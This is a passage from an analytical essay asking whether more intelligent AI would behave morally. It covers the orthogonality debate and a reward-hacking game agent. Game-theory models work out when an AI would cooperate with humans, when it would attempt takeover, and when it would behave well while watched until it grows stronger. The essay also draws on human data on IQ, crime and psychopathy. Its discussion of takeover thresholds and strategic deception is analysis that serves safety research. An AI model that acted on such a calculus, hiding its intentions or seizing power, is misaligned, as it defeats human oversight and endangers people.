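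Aaronson argues mainly from education. If intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, education could make people better at getting what they want but not make them want better things. He thinks it has done both. He credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women, and sees the Allied victory in the Second World War as further evidence that morality and intelligence go together.

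Human students, however, already have feelings that education can appeal to. Learning about the lives of slaves may lead someone to oppose slavery because they already dislike suffering, but it would not necessarily have the same effect on a machine with no such feelings. Aaronson seems to accept part of this argument, since he praised a reader's comment that evolution gave humans their drives, while engineers will choose the basic drives of AI.

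Aaronson also doubts that powerful AI will have one fixed goal. One could describe ChatGPT's goal as being helpful and inoffensive, as predicting the next word, as both, or as neither. He thinks an AI would not kill people to make paperclips if one of its goals were to seek and apply wisdom. That is plausible, but developers would have to give the AI that goal, or it would have to acquire it in training.

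He was less definite by 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name, he wrote that he did not know whether an AI's goals were orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". He told a reader that he was sceptical of strong forms of the orthogonality thesis but did not think the answer was obvious. Soon afterwards he discussed the question with Soares at LessOnline, a blogging conference in Berkeley. He mentioned the conversation in his account of the conference, *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, but did not report what either of them argued.

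### Agents that go round in circles for points

Reinforcement learning may be a common way for AI systems to become intelligent without acquiring good goals. Developers choose a reward function, a rule for scoring what a system does, and training changes the system so that it scores higher. Dung argues that a system can become excellent at maximising almost any reward function. One limit he mentions is that rewards must not be too rare, since a system that almost never receives one has little to learn from.

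He gives the example of AI systems that play video games. They often find ways to score points without playing as the designers intended, such as moving in circles forever. Suppose a racing game gives 1,000 points for finishing, which ends the game, but also gives 20 points a second for circling a group of targets that keep reappearing. After 50 seconds, an agent that circles the targets has scored as much as it would for finishing, and it can keep scoring. It may control the vehicle better than any human while doing something pointless.

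The designers wanted the agent to win the race, but they rewarded it for points, which separated its skill from sensible goals without any special effort on their part. Aaronson may be right that separating intelligence from good goals takes effort, but the effort that goes into ordinary training could be enough to separate them by accident.

Dung's argument depends on what counts as a goal. He uses the word in an undemanding sense, to describe a pattern in a system's behaviour. In that sense, the agent's goal is to collect points. A more complex system might develop a different goal that happened to go with high scores during training. Its goals would then be harder to predict from the reward function, but we would still have no particular reason to expect them to be moral.

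The example is also about a narrow skill. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward function to train a system that can solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only some reward functions produce such broad ability, that would limit the goals a superintelligence could have.

Such a limit might exclude trivial goals without excluding dangerous ones. A commenter on Aaronson's 2023 essay suggests that maximising shareholder value, which companies already have a strong incentive to pursue, is a likelier goal than making paperclips. An AI that learned to run a profitable company would have to learn about engineering, law, negotiation and forecasting. Rewarding profit might therefore produce very broad abilities, but it would also reward profitable fraud that went unnoticed.

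Dung is also unsure how far his argument applies to systems that learn in other ways. It is harder to say what final goal such a system would have, and some philosophers think that a system trained only to match examples has no goals. Developers train commercial LLMs both ways, first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning to change how they behave.

### Two reasons why smarter models might behave better

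If more capable LLMs turn out to behave better, the correlation could be intelligence-driven, meaning that intelligence itself improves their values. It could also be data-driven, meaning that human writing gives LLMs both knowledge and values, so the models that learn most from it improve in both. In that case, training that made a model more intelligent without teaching it values would not make it behave better.

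The difference matters when developers make AI more intelligent by means other than training on human writing. If intelligence itself causes the correlation, a system should become more moral however it gains its abilities, but if the training data causes it, only the abilities that come from human writing bring human values with them. AlphaZero is an extreme case because, as a commenter on Aaronson's 2025 post points out, it learned entirely from games it generated itself. It became superhuman at chess without learning anything about morality. But it knows only about board games, so it is weak evidence about systems with broad abilities.

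One participant in *Dialogue*, an online discussion of whether there is a "natural abstraction" of good (roughly, a concept of good that any sufficiently capable learner would arrive at), thinks LLMs support the intelligence-driven explanation. The participant claims that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, LLMs went from merely reflecting human values to understanding what it means to be good. The participant had earlier taken AlphaZero as strong evidence that a system can have strategic ability without moral ability.

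Even if the newer models do understand goodness better, this does not show that intelligence was the cause. Both explanations predict this improvement, and some or all of it might come from developers deliberately training models to behave well. A better test would compare models that learned from the same text and had the same training in good behaviour, but were trained to different levels of capability on unrelated tasks such as mathematics. If the intelligence-driven explanation is right, the most capable of these models should have the best values.

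If intelligence and good values are correlated because of training data, the correlation may weaken as more of a system's ability comes from reinforcement learning. Heylighen thinks LLMs have already absorbed most human knowledge and will gain less and less from further training on it, but he says extra computing power still helps a great deal with well-defined problems such as coding and proving theorems. A computer can check whether a program works or a proof is valid, so developers can reward success without collecting more human writing. This training reinforces whatever passes the check, including undetected cheating.

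A simple model shows what could happen. Let d be the ability that a system gets from human writing and r the ability it gets from reinforcement learning, so that its total ability is d + r. Let its moral conduct be

m = 0.5d + br,

where b is the effect of reinforcement learning on conduct. If the rewards have no moral effect, b is zero. If they encourage cheating b is negative, and if they encourage honesty it is positive. The table keeps d at 10 and increases r.

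| Total ability | Conduct if b = −0.1 | Conduct if b = 0 | Conduct if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 100 | −4 | 5 | 14 |

The three systems are identical until reinforcement learning begins. At an ability of 100 they are equally intelligent but behave very differently. Someone who had studied only systems that learned from text would see conduct improve steadily with ability, and might wrongly expect the improvement to continue.

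The model leaves out how values learned from text might affect what a system learns later. An LLM that already dislikes deception might look for honest ways to earn rewards, and so become more capable without becoming less moral. Or it might find that deception earns more reward and gradually lose its dislike of deceiving. The outcome probably depends on how often training rewards deception and whether developers notice and correct it.

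### A slope instead of a fixed level

The evidence gives some reason to expect more intelligent systems to behave more morally, but the strength of this correlation depends on how developers train them. One system could meet a moral standard that an equally intelligent system fails, because one developer rewarded honesty and the other rewarded only results. In that case, there would be no single level of intelligence at which AI becomes moral. The threshold could differ between training methods, and some methods might have none.

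Even a method that keeps a system close to human values may not make it reliable enough. Human writing reflects people who lie, take revenge and abuse power, as well as people who condemn these things. A system that learned its values from that writing might be about as moral as the people who wrote it. It would then fall short of a threshold that allows only one agent in a hundred to act immorally, unless developers found a way to teach it to behave better than people do.

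## Whether cooperation would make capable AI systems moral

An AI with no good values might behave well if good behaviour served its goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with help, and people rarely help someone they expect to cheat them. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser might keep its promises and leave people unharmed because this led to more paperclips in the long run. This argument does not require moral truths to exist, and it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because the AI's final goal never changes. Armstrong accepts that agents with almost any goal would benefit from being able to cooperate with others "of similar ability". The argument is weaker when their abilities differ.

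### When cooperation pays

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. If both cooperate, each gets R. If both betray, each gets a smaller payoff, P. If only one betrays, the traitor gets the largest payoff, T, and the victim gets the smallest. Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and the victim gets nothing. In a single game, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does. But if both follow this reasoning, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

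Repeating the game can change this. Let d be the discount factor, which is the value now of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is lower if a player is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose your partner cooperates until you betray them once, and then never cooperates again. If you always cooperate, you get R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). If you betray them now, you get T once and P in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

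R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d),

which simplifies to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the discount factor d must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If d is 0.9, a player gets 30 from cooperating and 14 from betrayal.

Intelligence could help agents to cooperate. A clever agent is more likely to foresee that cheating will hurt it later, and to remember who has cheated it before. But a highly intelligent AI might still give little weight to future rewards, for example because it expects its developers to replace it next week. Mutual betrayal is also a stable outcome, since neither agent gains by cooperating if the other always betrays. And cooperation can be immoral, as when two companies secretly fix their prices at their customers' expense.

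### When one side can remove the other

In the repeated game, a player who is betrayed remains in the game and can punish the betrayer in the next round. An AI powerful enough to remove its partner could avoid that punishment.

Suppose an AI gets 3 a round by cooperating with humans, but would get 6 a round if it took everything. An attempt to take over has a one-off cost of 10 and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the AI gets nothing from then on. These numbers are only illustrative. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30, and the attempt is worth 60p − 10. Attacking is better if

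60p − 10 > 30,

which means that p must be more than two thirds. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of success would lose by attacking, and one with a 90 per cent chance would gain.

Patience works differently in the two games. The table uses the same payoffs with three discount factors.

| Discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of betraying a partner who can punish | Chance of success above which removal pays |
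|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | Never pays |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 | 52% |

An AI that cares more about the future has more reason to cooperate with a partner it cannot remove, because the partner could punish it later. It also has more reason to remove the partner if it can, because it would then have everything to itself. If more intelligent AIs plan further ahead, they could therefore be more trustworthy while they cannot remove their partners and more dangerous once they can.

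An AI that expects to become stronger may also cooperate for longer than its present strength would suggest. If an attack now has a 70 per cent chance of success, it is worth 32. If five more rounds of cooperation would raise that chance to 95 per cent, waiting is worth about 40, and people watching during those rounds would see only good behaviour.

### Gauthier's contract

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known attempt to derive morality from self-interest. His book *Morals by Agreement* starts from the problem in the prisoner's dilemma, that everyone can end up worse off if each person directly pursues her own interest. Gauthier argues that rational people would therefore agree on moral rules and keep to them.

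It is hard to explain why anyone would keep an agreement when she could gain by breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes David Gauthier's answer, which is that people should become "constrained maximisers", who keep their agreements with others disposed to do the same, even when they could gain by cheating. Others can then trust them, so they get opportunities that known cheats would not.

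This works only if people can tell what others are like. Koons (1994) explains that Gauthier requires them to be "translucent", meaning that each has a reasonably good chance of recognising how another makes decisions. Suppose everyone else cooperates with anyone who seems honest, and the payoffs are those of the single prisoner's dilemma. An honest person whom others always recognise gets 3. A cheat gets 1 if recognised and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 − 4q if others recognise the cheat with probability q. Honesty is therefore better only if others recognise the cheat more than half the time. An AI might be far better than a human at appearing honest, and humans might be unable to hide much from it.

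Jean Hampton, another philosopher, objected more generally that if people are too self-interested to cooperate before making an agreement, the same self-interest will lead them to break it. Gauthier's reply depends on people changing their dispositions. An AI might find this easier than we do, since it could perhaps rewrite its own goals and let others inspect the result. But Miller and colleagues argued that an AI much more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to do so.

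Gauthier also tries to ensure that the bargaining starts fairly. Under his "Lockean proviso", adapted from John Locke, nobody may come to the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off. In 2013 he revised the theory and proposed that the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the smallest share any party gets of its own possible gains. These rules would protect the weak, but only if the strong have a reason to include them in the agreement.

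The contract theory of morality gives the strong no reason to treat the weak morally if the weak have nothing to offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone in the contract must be able to contribute to society, or at least threaten to disrupt it. Critics object that this leaves out animals and some severely disabled people. Even if nobody had gained an advantage by force, differences in natural ability could let some people dominate others. If AI became so capable that human work was worthless to it and human resistance couldn't harm it, the contract would leave us out too.

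### Waser's attractor

Mark Waser, who writes about machine ethics, gives cooperation a larger role. In his online statement *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, he says he will be ethical to get help, prevent interference and achieve his goals most effectively. He thinks evolution and history have shown that cooperation and ethics are "stable attractors".

An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards once it is close enough, as a marble near the bottom of a bowl rolls to the lowest point. In *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel applies this idea to societies. He defines an ethics as a voluntary code that leads agents to help others in ways they otherwise would not. If ethics is an attractor, a society that almost has an ethics will develop one. There may be other attractors, so a society that starts further away could settle into a quite different state.

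Goertzel thinks Waser's claim may hold for agents with roughly equal abilities. An oppressed human class can revolt because its members are naturally about as capable as their rulers. If one group were vastly more capable, he would expect its members to treat each other ethically and exploit everyone else. The weaker group's members would also develop ethics among themselves, but this would not protect them from the stronger group.

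Waser replied that slavery ended because it was less profitable in the long run than ethical cooperation, not because slaves revolted. Goertzel answered that slaves had never really been much less capable than their owners, so slavery was a poor test of what would happen if one group were. His answer is convincing. Slaves in Haiti also did end slavery there by revolt. And slavery lasted for thousands of years, so even if cooperation was always more profitable in the long run, that did not protect the people who died before slave owners gave up slavery.

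Waser's economic argument requires more than mutual gains from trade. An AI that is better than humans at every task can still gain by leaving some tasks to them and spending its own time on others. But humans also use land, energy and materials. Suppose human work is worth 2 units a day to the AI, and the resources that keep those humans alive would be worth 5 if the AI used them itself. The AI would then gain more by trading with the humans than by ignoring them, but it would gain the most by taking their resources.

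*Ethical Attractors* (Jariwala, 2025) claims to prove that some simple learning rules lead agents to stable cooperation in "potential games", in which a single quantity captures every player's incentive to change strategy. This is weak evidence about advanced AI, because we do not know whether the relationship between humans and AI would be such a game.

In a later work, *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, Waser considers giving an AI moral emotions that it could change no more easily than humans can change theirs, so he does not propose leaving everything to incentives. If designers have to supply these emotions, intelligence and the benefits of cooperation are not enough to make the AI moral.

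### A social contract with AI

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes a contract between humans and AI systems. She argues that developers now control AI systems by threatening to modify or delete them, which gives a system that aims to keep existing a reason to deceive them. She would give AI systems that qualify as agents two basic legal rights. Deleting such a system would be a crime, and each system would own the computing resources it needs and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts to produce its behaviour). In return, the systems would pay taxes and be legally responsible for what they do. Humans would extend these rights gradually as trust developed.

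The removal example shows how this could help. Suppose the AI has a 10 per cent chance of deletion after each round if it cooperates, and would escape this risk by taking over. Each future round is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, of the one before, so cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8. Attacking is the better choice if its chance of success is above 43 per cent. If humans reliably promise never to delete the AI, this threshold rises to 67 per cent. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of success would therefore attack without the promise but cooperate if humans made it.

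However, a promise not to delete an AI is valuable to it only while humans can delete it. Property rights could even hasten the loss of that ability by helping the AI acquire computers, money and influence.

Sekatskaya argues that a superintelligence would not use its new rights to prepare a takeover because other AIs would try to stop it, war would be costly and risky, and AIs would depend on humans to maintain power grids and supply chains. But she accepts that an advanced system might eventually automate all physical work with robots. It would then lose one of its main reasons to cooperate. She says that no contract can guarantee peace, and describes morality as mutually beneficial cooperation "under conditions of physical dependency". Her argument supports a contract while humans and AIs need each other, but not the claim that AI above some level of intelligence would reliably be moral.

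### Whether a stronger AI would still have to cooperate

Other AI systems might keep a powerful AI in check even if humans could not. Sekatskaya expects AIs to police one another because each would be at risk if one of them took over. This gives AIs a good reason to respect each other, but they could also agree to exploit us. She suggests that any social species would probably develop a rule against killing members of its own group, but that rule would not protect humans if AIs did not count us as part of theirs. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no Africans took part. The rivals restrained one another to some extent, but not for the benefit of the people whose land they were taking.

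We would be safer if some powerful AIs cared about us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who will make an agreement with Jane only if she also promises not to harm his dog, Rosko. Jane then has a reason to treat Rosko well even though he can do nothing for her. An AI that needed Bob's cooperation would likewise have to respect his wishes. But Rosko is safe only because Bob already cares about him, and Bob's cooperation with Jane does not explain why he cares.

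An AI might also behave well to protect its reputation. This works if other agents would refuse to deal with it after seeing it mistreat us, but they have a selfish reason to refuse only if they think it might mistreat them too. Many people happily buy from farmers who slaughter pigs, because they do not expect the farmers to harm their customers. Similarly, other AIs might see an AI's destruction of humanity as evidence of how it treats the weak, and still expect it to keep its agreements with the strong. Reputation also does not matter to an AI that can defeat everyone who might refuse to deal with it.

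Uncertainty about its own strength could make an AI more cautious. Suppose it thinks its chance of a successful takeover is equally likely to be 40 or 90 per cent. The average is 65 per cent, so an attempt is worth 29, slightly less than cooperating. But if the true figure were 90 per cent, an attempt would be worth 44, well above cooperating, so the AI would have a strong reason to find out which figure was right. A more intelligent AI would probably be better at finding out, so we should not expect this uncertainty to last.

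An AI that does not know how powerful it will become might also agree to protect the weak as insurance. Some philosophers defend care for disabled people in a similar way, since anyone might need it one day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who know they are healthy would be unwilling to pay as much for such insurance as people who are already disabled. Likewise, an AI that knew it was stronger than everyone else would have little reason to keep the agreement, unless it had earlier bound itself irreversibly.

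Finally, even the strongest AI on Earth could not be sure that nothing stronger existed elsewhere. An alien civilisation might punish those who destroy weaker species, or someone might be testing the AI in a simulation. *Message to Any Future AI* suggests that benevolence might be useful to most kinds of advanced AI, whatever their final goals. It also discusses a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an enormous reward or punishment should affect what we do.

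How much this would deter an AI depends on the size of the punishment. Suppose an AI is certain to defeat humanity, but there is a one per cent chance that a stronger agent will then take everything from it and impose a further loss, L. Attacking is better if

0.99 × 60 − 0.01L − 10 > 30,

so L would have to be at least 1,940, about 65 times the value of cooperation, to deter it. An AI that took such small chances of huge losses seriously might indeed spare us. But it would also have to consider stronger agents who would punish it for not taking over, or who wanted it to make different use of the Earth. Without evidence about which kind of agent is more likely, the possibility gives it no clear reason to be moral. The author of the message puts the improvement in our chances of survival from publishing it at only about one per cent.

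### Cooperating and caring

Armstrong observes that an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating if that no longer served its purpose. LessWrong's *Benevolence* distinguishes such agents, which help others as a means to something else, from agents that value others' well-being for its own sake.

These two kinds of agent may behave identically for years, until the first can gain by betraying someone who cannot respond. In the removal example, an AI that is certain to succeed gets 50 from attacking and 30 from cooperating. An AI that merely finds humans useful will therefore attack, while one that also cares about them will leave them alone if it regards their destruction as a loss of more than 20.

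Cooperation might gradually turn into real concern for others. Human sympathy and guilt probably evolved partly because they helped our ancestors work together, yet people can feel both towards strangers who will never help them in return. Gauthier likewise imagines that living by mutually beneficial rules would shape people's characters. Goertzel suggests that children learn ethics mainly by imitation, reward and correction, so much of it becomes unconscious and hard to reason away. Developers might produce similar concern in an AI by training it in situations where it benefits from cooperating.

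That training could also produce an AI that cooperates only when doing so benefits it. And an AI that came to care about others might later be able to remove that concern. Sekatskaya compares this to a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. An AI that cared about humans would refuse such a pill, as Gandhi would refuse one that made him want to kill, but an AI that had cooperated only as a means to other goals would have no reason to refuse.

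### A peak near equality of power

If cooperation is an AI's only reason to behave morally, it might behave best when it is about as powerful as the humans it deals with. A less capable AI may misjudge the consequences of cheating or fail to understand what others want. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at making agreements and foreseeing the consequences of breaking them. But once it can remove its partners without losing too much itself, further increases in capability give it more reason to do so.

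Such a peak is not a moral threshold, and it would not occur at any fixed level of intelligence. An AI of a given ability might have good reason to cooperate if it and other equally capable AIs depend on humans, but none if it has no rivals and runs its own factories. If all AIs became more capable together, they might keep treating each other morally while treating humans steadily worse.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argues that the human social contract has gradually moved towards equality, and that intelligent machines could reverse this by ending the roughly equal distribution of intelligence. He does not expect the machines' self-interest to prevent this, and calls for regulating the motives that people give them.

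People could also keep cooperation in an AI's interest for longer by making themselves harder to overpower. In the removal example, if the AI's loss from mounting an attack rose from 10 to 25, attacking would be its better option only if the chance of success were above 92 per cent. Better computer security and human control of power stations could have this effect for a while, but an AI might eventually find a way around them.

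## What human intelligence and conduct show

Humans are the only general intelligences with a long record of behaviour, so they are an obvious source of evidence on whether intelligence makes agents more moral. By some measures, more intelligent people behave slightly better on average, but much of the difference may come from other traits and circumstances that are correlated with intelligence in humans.

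### Intelligence and violent crime

Some of the best data come from Sweden, where military service used to be compulsory for men. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, compared the scores of 700,514 men on an army intelligence test taken at about 18 with their criminal records up to 2009. The test was scored from 1 to 9, with 5 as the average and two points equal to one standard deviation, or about 15 IQ points. The study counted convictions for violent crimes such as assault, robbery and homicide, but not sexual offences.

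Men with higher scores were less likely to have a violent conviction, all the way up the scale. Among the brothers in the study, those with a violent conviction had an average score of 3.8, and those without one averaged 5.2.

Frisell and colleagues modelled the chance of a conviction as

Φ(a − bs),

where s is a man's score, a is a constant, and Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a given value. They estimated b at 0.19. It fell only to 0.18 when they allowed for family income, growing up with a single mother, and the size of the town. When they compared full brothers with each other, which removes the effect of much that brothers share, it fell to 0.10.

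The table shows roughly what these estimates mean, assuming that 5.7 per cent of men with an average score have a violent conviction. That rate fits the overall rate of 6.6 per cent among full brothers.

| Test score | Approximate IQ | Share with a conviction if b = 0.19 | Share with a conviction if b = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 21% | 12% |
| 3 | 85 | 11% | 8% |
| 5 | 100 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
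| 7 | 115 | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 9 | 130 | 1.0% | 2.4% |

If acting morally only meant avoiding a violent conviction, and we tolerated one failure in a hundred, the men with the highest scores would roughly meet the standard. But a man can meet that standard while cheating pensioners out of their savings, or while beating his children if nobody reports him. These men also lived in a country where the police and courts could punish them, so we cannot infer from their records what they would have done with unchecked power.

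Newer research also finds that more intelligent people tend to be less violent. Dolan (2026), in *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores*, reports on a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by the psychologist Ángel Romero-Martínez and two colleagues. Among 33,118 participants, the correlations between intelligence and aggressive behaviour ranged from −0.09 to −0.20. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in aggression that is associated with intelligence, which is only about 1 to 4 per cent.

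The meta-analysis links low intelligence mainly to reactive violence, that is, impulsive outbursts in response to frustration or a threat. This finding is less relevant to AI, because the main worry is that an AI would carefully plan to take power, not that it would act on impulse.

### Other explanations for the link

Most of the evidence suggests that poverty is not the only reason intelligence and crime are correlated. According to *Mediating the Low Verbal Intelligence–Early Adult Offending Relationship With Pro-Aggression Attitudes*, an influential 1977 review by Hirschi and Hindelang found that people with lower IQ scores committed more offences, whether they came from upper-class or lower-class homes. Poverty may also have less effect on violence than people assume. A Finnish study of more than 650,000 people, *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric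 disorders*, compared siblings and found no causal link between childhood family income and later arrests for violent crime.

The link between intelligence and violence is weaker when brothers are compared, perhaps because the comparison removes other differences between families, such as how parents treat their children. Part of the drop comes from test error, because brothers tend to have similar intelligence and so more of the difference between their scores is due to chance. But Frisell and colleagues calculated that, for a test of the likely accuracy, this error would reduce b only to between 0.14 and 0.17. The further drop to 0.10 suggests that something brothers share affects both intelligence and violence.

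Some studies find a weaker link between intelligence and crime once they control for school performance, but intelligence may reduce crime partly by helping people do well at school. A clever pupil who becomes a dentist has more to lose by going to prison and can get what he wants legally. He may therefore commit fewer crimes without caring more about other people.

Self-control could also explain much of the link. *Executive Functioning and Offending Behavior*, by Griffith, Nowalis and Monroe-Gulick, pooled 37 studies of executive functioning, the abilities people use to plan and control their impulses. People involved with the justice system scored about half a standard deviation lower than others. Results varied a lot between studies, so the average is only a rough guide. Frisell and colleagues point out that comparing brothers would not remove the influence of traits like impulsivity,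 which are about as heritable as intelligence.

If self-control is the main reason why intelligent people commit less violence, we cannot expect an intelligent AI to be moral for the same reason. Self-control helps people do what they think best on reflection, and most people do not think it best to hurt others. Self-control would only make an AI with a bad goal better at pursuing it.

More intelligent criminals may also be better at avoiding conviction. If two groups contain equal shares of violent men, but the courts convict 40 per cent of those men in one group and 20 per cent in the other, the first group will seem twice as violent. Frisell and colleagues think that less intelligent offenders are probably easier to identify and do worse under interrogation, and that this explains part of the link they found. Differences in conviction are unlikely to explain the whole link, since earlier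 studies found a similar one when people reported their own offences.

### Psychopathy

Criminal records cover only what people do, but psychologists also measure how callous and manipulative people are. Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes a lack of empathy or remorse, deceitfulness and impulsivity. Research does not support the film stereotype of the psychopath as a genius, like Hannibal Lecter in *The Silence of the Lambs*.

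*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, so more intelligent people are very slightly less psychopathic on average. At that correlation, about 44 per cent of people with an IQ of 130 would be more psychopathic than average, compared with 50 per cent of people with an IQ of 100. An earlier version of the analysis (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) drew on 27,094 participants.

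Another meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, found a nearly identical correlation of −0.075 among 34,253 people. It found no significant link between intelligence and either narcissism or Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others and to lack firm moral standards. Far fewer studies covered those two traits.

The overall figure for psychopathy combines traits that relate differently to intelligence. In *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, more intelligent people scored lower on impulsive and criminal behaviour, but not on superficial charm and manipulation. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that these interpersonal traits went with slightly higher intelligence, while coldness towards others went with slightly lower intelligence. So more intelligent people seem to be less reckless and perhaps a little warmer, but no less inclined to manipulate others.

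The dark triad analysis also combined the raw data from seven studies, with 966 participants in total, and found a correlation of −0.32, much stronger than the roughly −0.1 in most of the individual studies. The combined correlation might be stronger because each study covered only a narrow range of people. It might also reflect differences between the groups, for example if the studies with the most psychopathic participants also had the least intelligent ones. The author thinks the larger meta-analysis may be more credible.

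The raw data can still show whether psychopathy falls steadily as intelligence rises or drops suddenly at some level. Curved lines fitted the data hardly better than a straight one, explaining about 11 per cent of the variation instead of 10, so there was no sign of a sudden drop. But the average IQ in these studies was only 93, and if the scores followed a normal curve, only about three of the 966 participants had an IQ above 130. The data therefore could not reveal a sudden change among highly intelligent people.

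### Cooperation in repeated games

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can observe everyone's choices directly. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos gave participants an intelligence test and split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups. The members of each group then played games with each other for money, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

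Groups of more intelligent players and groups of less intelligent players began by cooperating about equally often. Cooperation then became very common in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. More intelligent players seemed better at seeing that a quick gain from betrayal would lead to larger losses later. Agreeableness, the personality trait of being kind and considerate, also increased cooperation, but only for a while.

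This is good evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate when they benefit from it, but much weaker evidence that it makes them care about each other. When the researchers made each game likely to end sooner, which reduced the benefit of cooperating, the more intelligent groups no longer cooperated more than the others. The players also had no way to remove each other from the game.

### Ethics professors

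If people behave badly because they have not thought enough about morality, professional ethicists should behave unusually well. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields in the United States. They asked about things like voting, giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. For some of these, they could also check what the professors did.

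The ethicists had stricter moral views on some issues, but did not behave clearly better than the other groups on any of them. For example, about 60 per cent of the ethicists said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, not much below the 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy. When Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the study in German-speaking countries, they also found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. Vegetarianism was the exception, since the ethicists there reported eating less meat.

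The studies test whether extensive moral knowledge and reflection improve conduct, not whether intelligence does, since all these professors are presumably intelligent. Moral knowledge would have to improve conduct for an AI to become moral by discovering the moral truth, but among ethicists it usually seems to make little difference. A defender of the idea could reply that the ethicists have not found the moral truth, or that the behaviours in the survey are too minor to matter. Both replies are possible, but if ethical insight does not change even minor behaviour such as answering emails, it would be strange if it stopped a superintelligence from taking over the world.

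### Brilliant people on both sides

Armstrong uses the lives of famous scientists to argue that intelligence has little effect on ethics. He describes Darwin as very humanitarian, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as amoral, and Newton as vindictive. His examples of evil behaviour include the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with homemade bombs, and Shirō Ishii, a Japanese army doctor who ran lethal experiments on prisoners.

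These examples show that great intelligence does not guarantee morality, but not how often intelligent people are immoral. Anyone could make a similar list of brilliant philanthropists. Armstrong notes that few scientists have been in a position to show truly evil behaviour, so most other scientists may have been good or may just have lacked the opportunity.

Aaronson, by contrast, thinks the Second World War is evidence that intelligence and morality are linked. He calls the war "a gargantuan, civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis" and argues that the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted more intelligent and thoughtful people. The physicists who built the atomic bomb and the mathematicians who broke German codes worked for the Allies. He admits that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but says they were mostly second-rate academics who resented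 better ones. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions.

The war is weak evidence for a general connection between intelligence and morality. The Allies included the Soviet Union under Stalin, one of the cruellest rulers of the century, and the Soviet army did most of the land fighting against Germany. Many of the scientists Aaronson has in mind were Jewish and left Europe because the Nazis had taken their jobs and threatened their lives. They would have had good reason to leave even if they were selfish.

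The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to Nazi leaders on trial at the main Nuremberg trial, and all of them scored above average. Hermann Göring, who had ordered preparations for the murder of Europe's Jews, scored 138, higher than about 99 per cent of people.

Aaronson may still be right that decent societies have an advantage because talented people prefer to live in them. But this advantage depends on needing talented people, and an AI that could copy itself a million times would not have to attract them.

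### Moral progress

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over the centuries and that better reasoning is one of several causes. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, with especially large gains in abstract reasoning. Pinker thinks that people who reason abstractly find it easier to set aside their own point of view, which makes them less likely to accept a rule that lets them enslave others but protects them from being enslaved.

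This fits some of the history well. Opponents of slavery used such arguments, and people in many countries now condemn torture and public executions that their ancestors enjoyed.

But many other things changed at the same time. People became richer, governments became better at preventing violence, and trade gave strangers a reason to keep the peace. Reformers also had to organise, and many enslaved people fought for their own freedom. The timing also doesn't fit a simple link with intelligence. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, before most of its people had much schooling. A century later Germany, which had some of the best universities in the world, started the most destructive war in history.

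Even if reasoning was a major cause of moral progress, that progress took place in societies over many generations. Aristotle was far more intelligent than most people alive today, but he defended slavery, which schoolchildren now know is wrong because other people worked it out, argued about it and passed it on. The brain has changed little since Aristotle's time, so an agent with a given natural ability can have very different morals depending on what it learns from others. This counts against the idea that agents become moral at a fixed level of intelligence.

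### How humans treat animals

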